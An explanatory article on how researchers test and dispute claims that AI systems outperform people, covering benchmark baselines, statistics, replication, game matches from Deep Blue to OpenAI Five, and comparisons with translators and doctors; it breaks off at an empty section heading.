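# How researchers settle disputed claims of superhuman AI performance

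## What a claim of superhuman performance says and how it is tested

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared their programs with people since the early days of the field. When a program beats a chess champion or does better than doctors on a set of medical scans, its developers may announce that it outperforms humans. Other researchers often dispute such claims. They usually accept the program's score but question whether the people were good at the task, whether the program had already been given the questions, and whether the test had much to do with the skill the developers claimed.

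A full claim of superhuman performance is that a specific system does better than a specific group of people at a specific task under specific conditions. Headlines usually leave out some of these details. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention in machine learning by which researchers consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline. The baseline is the measured performance of the people the system is compared with, so the comparison depends heavily on how that performance was measured.

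### The parts of a claim

Anyone who wants to check a superhuman claim needs to know which system and version the testers ran, and how much computing power it used. They also need to know which tasks it did, which people did the same tasks, how the testers scored the answers, and how much time, which tools and how many attempts each side had.

Suppose a company builds a program that finds mistakes in contracts. It plants 100 mistakes in a stack of contracts and gives the stack to the program and to ten lawyers, who have one hour each. The program finds 84 mistakes and the average lawyer finds 76, so the company announces a superhuman contract checker. When the lawyers get three hours instead, with everything else unchanged, they find 91 on average and beat the program. Both results are correct, but the one-hour result matters to a client who needs the contracts back within the hour and probably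 not to one about to sign a merger.

The choice of people had the same effect in a real contest, reported in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. FrontierMath is its benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring them) for hard mathematics. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts met on 30 March 2025, according to the invitation, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*. They formed eight teams and had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. Their opponent was o4-mini, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) that newer models have long since overtaken. It solved 22% of the questions, which was more than the average team's 19% but less than the teams' combined 35%, which counts every question that at least one team solved.

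Neither comparison is quite fair. Pooling the teams gives the humans up to eight tries at each question against the model's one, while no single team had experts in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for the contest would be between 20% and 30%. The model beat the average team by less than one question out of 23, which is too small a lead to support a claim that it outperforms humans. Epoch AI then estimated human scores on the full benchmark by reweighting for difficulty, and got 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled teams. The same method gave the model about 37%, but it had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjustment is not very reliable.

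Most comparisons of this kind test people and programs under different conditions, because the two work so differently. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) takes its human scores from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants have five hours a day for three tasks. The AI it tested gave one response per run. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of programming contests, AI usually does better in short contests than in long ones, partly because a model can write and test far more candidate programs in a few hours than a person can.

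*ALE-Bench* also shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a model outperforms people. It compares o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, with human contestants rated between 2050 and 2150. The model performed at 2400 or better on 5.0% of problems, compared with 4.0% for the contestants, but at 1600 or better on only 32.5%, compared with 56.2% for the contestants.

### Weak human baselines

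Testing a small group of people gives an unreliable measure of human performance. Suppose a system scores 80% on a test, while five experts average 70% with a standard deviation (the typical distance of an expert's score from the average) of 10 points. The system seems to be ahead by 10 points.

Five people give only a rough idea of how experts in general would do. The standard error of their average is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. For a sample of five, the usual 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 12 points, on each side, so the true average for experts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. The system's 80% is inside that range, so the test does not show that the system is better than such experts. With seven experts and the same average and spread, the top of the range would be about 79%. Even then, the result would apply only to the average expert.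 If scores follow a bell curve, roughly one expert in six would still beat the system. The system's own score is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4 points if the test had 100 questions.

Published human baselines have had worse problems than small samples. By 2023, the best systems had passed the human score on six of the ten language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. On one task, a set of yes-or-no questions, people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. On another, the workers earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read carefully. Most tasks took the majority vote of several people as the human answer, but one averaged individual scores, which usually gives a lower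 result. Some of the official answers were wrong. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and no evidence for the opposite either.

Who the people are matters as much as how many there are. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that testers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose to restate scores relative to the whole world's population, using a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. The scores then depend on how accurate the model's estimates are. Few users need a comparison with the whole population, since a program can read X-rays better than the average adult and still be worse than almost everyone who reads them for a living.

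A more modest remedy is to make testers describe their baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any difference between the human test and the AI test. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. Reporting these details lets an outsider do the arithmetic above, but it doesn't improve the baseline itself.

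### How a correct score can mislead

Average-case performance is how well a system does against typical inputs or opponents, and worst-case performance is how well it does against ones chosen to defeat it. Most benchmarks measure only average-case performance, but worst-case performance can be far lower. This is why Go programs that beat champions can lose to weak players.

A system can also be unreliable without any adversary. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 simple prompts in 136 families, each with four close variants of one question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as passed only if the model got all four variants right on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of families. This is not quite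 a worst-case figure, because nobody picked the questions to defeat these particular models, although the writers kept only prompts that at least one somewhat older model had failed.

The test collected less data from people than from models. Four people answered the original question of each family once, and got 90.8% right. Kelly and colleagues kept only the families whose original question at least three of the four solved, which raises the human figure. On single tries, the best models appear to do better than the average rater, on questions that the testers chose because people find them easy and models had trouble with them. People also make careless mistakes, but no rater had to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

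A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out its full ability. In the same exam, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35.3% of families on a low reasoning setting and 67.6% on a high one. The number of attempts also matters. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. A claim that a model solves 60% of a set of problems is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. Weak elicitation understates ability, which is most worrying when a developer wants to show that a model *cannot* do something.

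Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in what a model learned from or could look up, has the opposite effect. Declerck and colleagues cite an early language model called BART, whose accuracy on one question set fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. A related but subtler problem arises when researchers reuse one test for years and keep the methods that happen to do well on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats this as violating a basic condition, that the test data and the model be independent of each other. Without independence, a score on the test is weak evidence of how the model would do on any other questions.

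Test makers can guard against leaks by keeping questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544. A prospective test is safer still because its answers do not yet exist when the system responds, as when a model forecasts next month's election. But everyone has to wait for the result, and few tasks take this form.

A score may also be honestly reported and uncontaminated and still measure the wrong thing. A proxy measure is an easily computed quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks are valuable as proxies for real-world performance, but that they also make performance an explicit target for developers to optimise. These two roles conflict because developers can improve the proxy without improving the outcome. Machine translation researchers long relied on BLEU, an automatic score of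 the overlap between a program's translation and a human one, but Declerck and colleagues point out that readers do not always prefer the system with the higher BLEU score. The dispute over AI-designed chip layouts involves a similar concern, because a quick estimate stood in for the quality of the finished chip.

### Repeating a disputed result

A natural way to test a doubtful claim is replication, in which other people try to obtain the reported result. Replication comes in several kinds. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, calls it reproducibility when a different team gets the result with the same set-up and replicability when the set-up differs. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) notes that many scientists use the two words interchangeably. It is therefore safer to describe what the second team did.

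The team may rerun the original code on the original data. Success shows that the developers reported their output correctly, but any bug in the code also affects the rerun. The team may instead rebuild the method from its published description, which *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls independent reproducibility. This removes the old bugs but may well introduce new ones. Or the team may test the same claim with a different experiment, using new tasks or a new design. A claim that survives this has much stronger support than one that has only survived a rerun.

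If a rebuilt system does not reach the reported score, the result is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false or the second team may have built the system badly. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Experiments take skill that nobody can fully write down, so the surest sign of a competent experiment is that it gives the right result. Collins writes in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018) that when the two sides disagree about what the right result is, the argument "can go on for ever".

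His main case was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking up about seven a day. That was roughly a thousand times more than theory allowed, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on the book, recounts that Weber criticised all six and that his own critics found fault with five. If Weber's detector was the only one that worked properly, the six failures were not evidence against his claim.

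By 1975 nearly all physicists had nonetheless rejected the claim, but why they did so is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) defends the philosopher Allan Franklin's view that they made a reasoned judgment. The critics had exchanged data and programs and tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own recordings. They had also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them, which Weber could not do with his. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false detections.

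Collins replies that the pulses settled the dispute only because Weber accepted them as a stand-in for gravitational waves. Weber could have objected, he says, that a jolt to one end of a bar is not the same as a wave passing through all of it. Collins also says that certain scientists had to make a determined effort to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. On his web page, he denies ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

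Franklin seems right that the evidence against Weber was strong, and Collins is right that a calibration settles a dispute only for those who accept it. Both views support agreeing on the check before anyone knows its result. A team that rebuilds a disputed AI system can first show that its version matches a result nobody disputes. Better still, the two sides can fix the tasks, the people, the computing budget and the scoring in advance. Physicists can now settle such disputes more easily because they can judge a detector by whether it finds gravitational waves, whose detection in 2015 was widely accepted.

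### Who can rule on a claim

When the sides cannot agree, several bodies can rule, each on a different question. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper supports its conclusions, usually without running the code. Journal editors can correct or retract the paper later. Contest organisers set the rules and keep the questions secret, so their verdicts are hard to dispute, but those verdicts apply only to the contest's conditions. Courts decide legal questions, such as whether an employer dismissed someone unlawfully, and may bring out evidence about a system without ruling on how good it is. Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its model or review its safety claims. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that AI companies need such evaluators for the same reason that companies cannot audit their own accounts.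 Several of these researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison with auditing is reasonable. However, outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access to the model, whereas auditors usually have a legal right to see a company's accounts.

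## Matches against human champions, 1997 to 2019

Games gave AI researchers a test of superhuman claims that the public could follow. The rules are fixed, the score is clear, and tournaments have identified the best human players. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin created a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion, and no one won it until 1997. By 2019 developers had staged similar contests in Go, poker and two video games. People rarely disputed the scores, but they did argue about how much luck was involved, whether the program had secret help, and whether both sides had played under the same conditions.

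### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996 but lost a rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Most of the later controversy is about the second game of the rematch.

Chess programs of that period usually took any material offered, so Kasparov set a trap that let Deep Blue win pawns with its queen but would give him a strong counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved a bishop to a square that prevented the counterattack. Kasparov resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the opposing king.

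Kasparov said he could not understand how a computer could find the bishop move and then miss an easy draw, and he suggested that people had chosen some of the moves. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue at first preferred the queen move, but its estimate of that move fell as it searched deeper. It then spent about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, settling on the alternative. This was within the depth it could search, but the drawing line ran slightly beyond it. In *Deep Blue*, the machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list "a strong emphasis on search extensions" among the reasons for its success, meaning it followed some lines much further than others. A machine built this way can find a hard move and still miss a draw that looks simple to a person.

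Kasparov asked for printouts of the computer's calculations, and IBM declined to provide them during the match. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on the IBM team, explained that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his analysis halfway through a match. That is a reason to withhold the printouts until the match ended, but not afterward. Hoekenga writes that IBM handed them over the next day, yet Kasparov wrote in *Time* later that month that he still did not have the complete set. Both accounts could be true if IBM handed over only some of the printouts at first.

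In a comment below Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), a reader who signed with Benjamin's name wrote that IBM eventually put the logs on its website. Another reader quotes Benjamin as saying that the logs list every move as the computer's preferred choice just before it played it, but objects that IBM could have added the moves before printing. There is no evidence that IBM did so, but logs it released itself afterwards cannot rule this out. The computer scientist Ken Thompson, an outside expert, watched the machine during the match, but Kasparov complained in an interview with Doggers, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that it crashed more than once and that no observer could check what happened when the operators restarted it.

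A rematch under better conditions would have been far more informative. Kasparov proposed ten games over 20 days, with an organiser other than IBM. He also wanted the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games, played in front of his representative, because he had seen no games by the new version before the 1997 match. IBM turned him down and retired the machine. Benjamin, in his comment, and Kasparov, in his interview, both said IBM did this because it had nothing to gain from another match. After that, nobody outside the company could test what Deep Blue would play in the disputed position.

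Stronger programs later provided indirect evidence. Silver reports that three leading chess engines of 2015 all chose the same pawn exchange as Deep Blue. One of them found that the queen move would have kept a large advantage if Deep Blue had followed it with the bishop move, so Deep Blue's choice was less critical than Kasparov had thought. Kasparov wrote in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* that he had been wrong about the second game and owed the team an apology, in a passage that the chess forum user dkl quotes in *Deep Blue*. The engine on Kasparov's laptop rated the bishop move slightly higher after less than ten seconds.

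Kasparov's accusation rested on the mistaken belief that no machine could play such a move. None of this proves that Deep Blue found the move unaided, and Kasparov told Doggers years later that IBM had never properly explained it.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did not settle which was the better player. Three of the six games were draws, and Deep Blue won two of the other three. If the sides had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Deep Blue would have won at least two of the three half the time. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. In the last game he made a known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat also pointed out that IBM paid for Deep Blue to play the champion directly, without having to qualify by beating other grandmasters, so nobody knew how it would do against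 players with other styles.

The evidence from the following years supports their caution. Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov tied both his matches against programs in 2003. Kasparov considers those programs no weaker than Deep Blue and says the competition ended in 2005 or 2006. Later programs running on much cheaper hardware made it clear that computers play better chess than people.

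### AlphaGo and the odds of a short match

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far more possible moves than chess, and in 1997 the best programs still lost to people with less than a year's experience. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, whom the company called the top player of the past decade. AlphaGo won 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*). Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo answered his brilliant 78th move with a mistake.

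Five games is a small sample. The match's rules did not allow draws, and the organisers had said that all five games would be played whatever the score. If the two sides were evenly matched and the games were independent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. AlphaGo wins exactly four games in five of these sequences, one for each game it could lose, and all five games in one sequence. Its chance of winning at least four games is therefore 6/32, or about 19%. The chance that either side wins at least four is twice that.

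AlphaGo's 4–1 score is still some evidence that it was the stronger player. If AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning each game, the probability of a score of exactly 4–1 was 41%, compared with 16% if the players were equal. The score is therefore 2.6 times as likely under the first hypothesis, which should shift opinion somewhat but would not persuade a determined sceptic.

Around New Year 2017, an unknown account called Master began beating professionals on Go servers, and DeepMind soon confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. It won 60 games and lost none, including three against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. An evenly matched player would win 60 games in a row about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Even a player with a 95% chance of winning each game would do so less than 5% of the time.

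These online games were fast, which is a disadvantage for people. In May 2017, however, Ke Jie played AlphaGo three times with hours of thinking time. He had also been able to study the 60 online games, which had been published, and Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, describe him opening the first game with an unusual corner placement that the program favoured. He lost 3–0. The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world’s top Go player, marking AI’s superiority over human mind* quotes him calling the program "perfect, flawless, without any emotions". An equally strong player would win all three games one time in eight, so this result alone would mean little, but together with the 60 online games it left no reasonable doubt that AlphaGo now beat the best professionals in normal play.

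Strictly speaking, the doubt they removed was about a different program. Okun reports that DeepMind's David Silver said in a talk that the 2016 version had learned from hundreds of thousands of skilled human games, whereas Master trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put Master roughly 1,000 points above the 2016 version on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 75% and a 1,000-point lead means more than 99%. They also report that an even newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the 2016 one by 100 games to 0.

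Ratings based on games between related programs may exaggerate the gap between Master and the version that played Lee in Seoul, but the gap was clearly large. Master's record is therefore weak evidence of whether the Seoul version was better than Lee. The main evidence for that is still the five games they played. Few people care about the question any more, because better versions arrived within a year.

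### Poker and the problem of luck

Luck is a much bigger problem in poker, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one with bad cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player game, each side holds two private cards, shares up to five public ones, and may bet all its chips at any time. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus won about $1.77 million in play-money chips, or about $14.70 a hand. The larger of the two compulsory opening bets was $100, and each player began every hand with $20,000.

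An advantage of this size is hard to detect in a short match. Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of $1,500, a round but plausible figure for such large stacks. After 1,000 hands, the standard error of the average is 1,500/√1,000, or about $47 a hand, more than three times the advantage. After 120,000 hands, it is about $4.30, and the advantage is 3.4 standard errors. Brown and Sandholm reported a confidence level of 99.98%, which fits this rough estimate. On the same assumptions, the advantage would take about 42,000 hands to reach two standard errors, and four times as many if the true advantage were half as large.

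Two years earlier, poker professionals finished $732,713 ahead of Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, over 80,000 hands. With the same standard deviation, that lead is only about 1.7 standard errors. The researchers called the result a statistical tie, but many of the players and their fans saw it as a win.

The organisers of the 2017 match reduced the effect of luck by using every deal twice. They split the professionals into pairs and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. If one member held two aces against Libratus's two kings, the other held the kings against Libratus's aces. If *s* is Libratus's average advantage from skill and *L* is the luck of a particular deal, its result is roughly *s* + *L* in one room and *s* − *L* in the other, and the average of the two is about *s*.

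In practice the luck cancels only partly. Suppose the professional with the kings loses $3,000 and the professional with the aces wins $3,400. The pair is $400 ahead because of how everyone bet rather than who had the aces. But the $400 also reflects differences between the two professionals, and any public cards that only one of them stayed in long enough to see.

The organisers also removed the luck of the last cards when both players had bet everything. For example, two aces beat two kings about 82% of the time if no public cards have appeared yet. The player with the aces would normally win or lose the whole $40,000 pot. The match rules instead credited each player with the average outcome, about $32,800 for the aces and $7,200 for the kings. This favours neither side, because it reduces the swings without changing the average. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of hands needed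 for an equally precise result to a quarter.

The length of the match also gave the four professionals nearly three weeks to look for weaknesses. They compared notes in the evenings, and their prize money depended on their results. Each night, Libratus computed better responses to the bet sizes that had given it trouble. The result is therefore evidence about a program that used a supercomputer and was updated nightly, and a version without the updates might have done worse.

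### Speed and sight in video games

In chess, Go and poker, players take turns, so it matters little that a person moves by hand and a program sends a signal. In a real-time video game, quick and accurate clicking can win a battle against an opponent who planned better. StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight over a map much larger than the screen, was the main test of how much this speed and accuracy matter.

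DeepMind announced in January 2019 that its program AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), by 5–0 each. The games were limited to one map and one of the game's three races, which was not the race TLO normally played. The professionals also faced a different version of the program in each game, so a weakness they found in one game might be gone in the next.

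Players objected most strongly to how AlphaStar clicked. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390. But an average can include much faster bursts during fights. A program that makes 200 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 in the tenth also averages 280. AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 a minute in some battles, and nearly all of its clicks had a purpose, while people playing at high speed waste many clicks repeating commands. It could therefore control groups of soldiers in several places more precisely than any person can.

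The program also received information about every visible part of the map at once, though it could not see through the fog that hides enemy forces. A human player sees one screen at a time and has to move the view around. For a live game on the day of the announcement, DeepMind used a new version that also had to move its view, and MaNa won.

One game is weak evidence that the wider view explained the earlier wins, though many viewers concluded that it did. The new version had also trained for only about a week, and MaNa had a month to think about his five defeats. To isolate the effect of the view, DeepMind would have had to give two versions the same training and play many games with each.

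DeepMind instead ran a broader test, published in *Nature* in October 2019. AlphaStar played on the game's public ranking system under anonymous accounts, with all three races and a movable camera view. After consulting TLO, DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Each action could combine a selection, a command and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions, so the limit was looser than it sounds. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This claim was better supported than the January one but more modest, since about one ranked player in 500 was still rated higher.

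In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. The system received the state of the game as data instead of reading it from a screen, and OpenAI built in a reaction delay of about a fifth of a second. The professionals were playing a reduced version of the game. Teams could choose from only 17 of its more than 100 characters, and the rules excluded some abilities, such as those that let one player control several units. Two games are even weaker evidence than AlphaGo's five, since a team of equal strength would win both a quarter of the time.

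A few days later OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Most of the opponents were much weaker than OG, so the 99.4% doesn't estimate how often the system would beat champions. A team that won once may have been lucky, but a few teams found strategies that beat the system repeatedly. The system was not learning during the event, so a strategy that worked once could work again. OG played two games and had little chance to experiment, so it had no real opportunity to find such a strategy.

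### What a match can establish

A match can show that a particular program, on particular hardware, beat particular people under agreed rules. It supports the larger claim that the program is the better player only if there are enough games to rule out luck and both sides accept the conditions as fair. Deep Blue never met both requirements, AlphaGo met them over a series of events, and Libratus came closest to meeting them in a single event.

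The opponents' knowledge also matters. AlphaStar's anonymous games measured its average-case performance well because it met many players who were behaving normally, but the anonymity also kept those players from preparing for it. OpenAI's open event let people come back and try a different approach, which makes it a better, though still limited, test of worst-case performance. Even AlphaGo Master's unbeaten run against professionals did not rule out the kind of weakness that researchers later found in comparable Go programs.

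People have often taken these matches as evidence of much more than skill at a game. In 1989, after beating Deep Blue's predecessor, Kasparov said that a computer able to defeat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he thought impossible. Deep Blue defeated him in 1997, but it could only play chess.

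## Comparisons with translators and doctors, 2018 to 2026

Translations and diagnoses are harder to score than chess games. Two good translators will translate the same sentence differently, and doctors may disagree about a patient even after all the test results are in. Anyone who compares a program with people in these fields has to choose who judges the work, what the judges see, and what help the people may use. Developers and researchers have announced that AI matched translators and surpassed doctors. In both fields, making different choices changed the verdicts or cast doubt on them.

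### Microsoft's claim about Chinese news

A Microsoft team announced in March 2018 that its program translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people give to a machine's translations and to human ones. The team did not claim that the program was better than translators, or that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

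The articles came from a 2017 contest at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Microsoft paid for new human translations, written from scratch, and hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. Because some workers rate more harshly than others, Hassan and colleagues converted each score into standard deviations above or below the worker's own average. They mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the work of anyone who did not spot them.

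The best version of the program averaged 69.0 points (0.237 on the converted scale), and the new human translation averaged 68.5 (0.220). The difference was not statistically significant, so the program had reached parity by Microsoft's definition.

Under this definition, a worse test makes parity easier to reach. If three people had rated ten sentences each, even a mediocre program might have tied with the translators. Microsoft's test was much larger, with at least 1,827 ratings per system. Converted scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error of the difference was roughly √(2/1,827), or 0.033. The 95% interval for the program's lead runs from about −0.05 to +0.08 standard deviations. The workers rated the same sentences several times, so the true interval is wider, but a large difference between the scores they gave the program and the translators is unlikely.

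It was less clear that the workers could tell a very good translation from a fairly good one. They also rated translations people made by correcting Google Translate's output, and in four of the six rounds these tied with the ones written from scratch. The comparison also depended on the choice of translator. The contest's official human translation, which contained known errors, averaged 62.1, well below the program's score.

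### Two retests with professional translators

Microsoft published its translations and ratings, so critics could test the disputed output without rebuilding the program. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk kept the same human and machine translations but changed the judges and the task. They hired professional translators and used only articles originally written in Chinese. The translators saw both versions side by side and picked the better one or called a tie, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article of about eight sentences. Four of them also saw the Chinese and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while four others saw only the translations and judged which was better English.

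| What the translators judged | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | No |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | Yes |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | Yes |
| Quality of the English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | Yes |

The professionals also had no clear preference between the two versions when they judged the meaning of single sentences, the question closest to Microsoft's. They preferred the human version once they saw whole articles. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the program called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who sees only one of those sentences might accept the name, but a reader of the article would think there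 were several apps. The program made this kind of mistake because it translated each sentence separately, and Microsoft's workers had little chance of noticing because they judged sentences one at a time too.

The evidence on meaning is only moderate. If the translators had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 104 to 74 would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the judgments were independent, although four people judged the same articles. The preference for the human translator's English is much clearer. The translators showed it even when judging single sentences, and Microsoft had not asked its workers about the quality of the English.

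*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the contest's 2,001 Chinese sentences came from English news that the organisers had translated into Chinese. Microsoft's program was translating these sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. Here, the ratio of distinct words to total words was 13% higher in the sentences originally written in Chinese than in the translated ones.

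Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google versions of each sentence, with the neighbouring sentences visible. They turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating game players in which a higher score means more comparisons won. For texts originally in Chinese, the human version scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For texts originally in English, Microsoft's version scored 1.06 and the human version 0.77, but the difference was not significant. On the Chinese originals, the human version led by 1.05 with the professionals as judges and by 0.38 with the researchers, and the smaller lead was not significant.

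Toral and colleagues used only five judges, but they also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, which kept the judges and procedure of the original study. The crowd workers had rated the human translations about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when the text was originally Chinese, but there was no gap when it was originally English. Combining the two groups had hidden a modest human lead, although the evidence for it was borderline (p = 0.06 in one analysis and below 0.05 in another). Läubli and colleagues found no such lead when professionals compared the meaning of single sentences from Chinese originals, so the two retests reach similar conclusions but agree less about the cause.

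Neither retest provides much evidence about current translation software. Large language models can translate an entire article at once, which lets them translate a name the same way throughout. WMT has also changed its tests. For the 2025 contest, the organisers chose difficult texts, gave the systems whole documents and hired professionals to mark the errors. General-purpose language models were among the strongest systems. How they compare with professional translators still depends on the languages and the kind of text, so a tie on news would not show that they match professionals on novels, or in a language with little written material to learn from.

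### Doctors and written cases

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from that year, on written medical cases. The tasks included listing possible diagnoses and deciding what to do next. For some tasks, the human baseline came from doctors who had taken part in earlier experiments.

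*Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) describes one of these, a randomised trial led from Stanford. Ninety-two doctors decided how to manage five written cases based on real patients. Doctors who could use the internet and medical references averaged 35.7%, doctors who also had the chatbot GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The doctors without GPT-4 had their usual references, so a lack of help does not explain their lower average. But the case writers had already selected and organised the facts, which is part of a doctor's job.

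Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, announced in 2025, was tested on harder cases and outperformed doctors by a much larger margin. The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors. It starts with a short summary of a patient and must ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before it names a disease. Microsoft used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system got 80% to 85.5% right, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.

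The doctors, who worked on 56 of the cases, could not use search engines or textbooks or ask a colleague. Margondai and colleagues object to this, and also note that the doctors were generalists and that Microsoft was testing its own system. A generalist faced with a case unusual enough to appear in a medical journal would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist, so the 20% is probably far below what a patient with such a disease can expect from medicine as a whole.

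Microsoft's test and a Google experiment, although they differ, together suggest that Microsoft's system would still have beaten generalists who had their usual tools, but by less than the headline figures. Google used 302 cases from the same journal. Twenty internists who could search the web included the right disease among up to ten possibilities 44.4% of the time. A Google model did so 59.1% of the time by itself, and doctors who used that model did so 51.7% of the time. Microsoft did not test its system against the specialists who would normally see such patients.

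A system that readily suspects rare diseases also scores better on strange cases. Suppose it detects a certain disease in 90% of people who have it and wrongly suspects it in 5% of those who do not. It would find 90 of 100 journal cases of the disease. Among 10,000 ordinary patients, of whom 10 have the disease, it would find 9 and wrongly suspect the disease in about 500 others. A collection of journal cases would not reveal these false alarms, because everyone in it has an unusual illness.

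### The American Medical Association's objections

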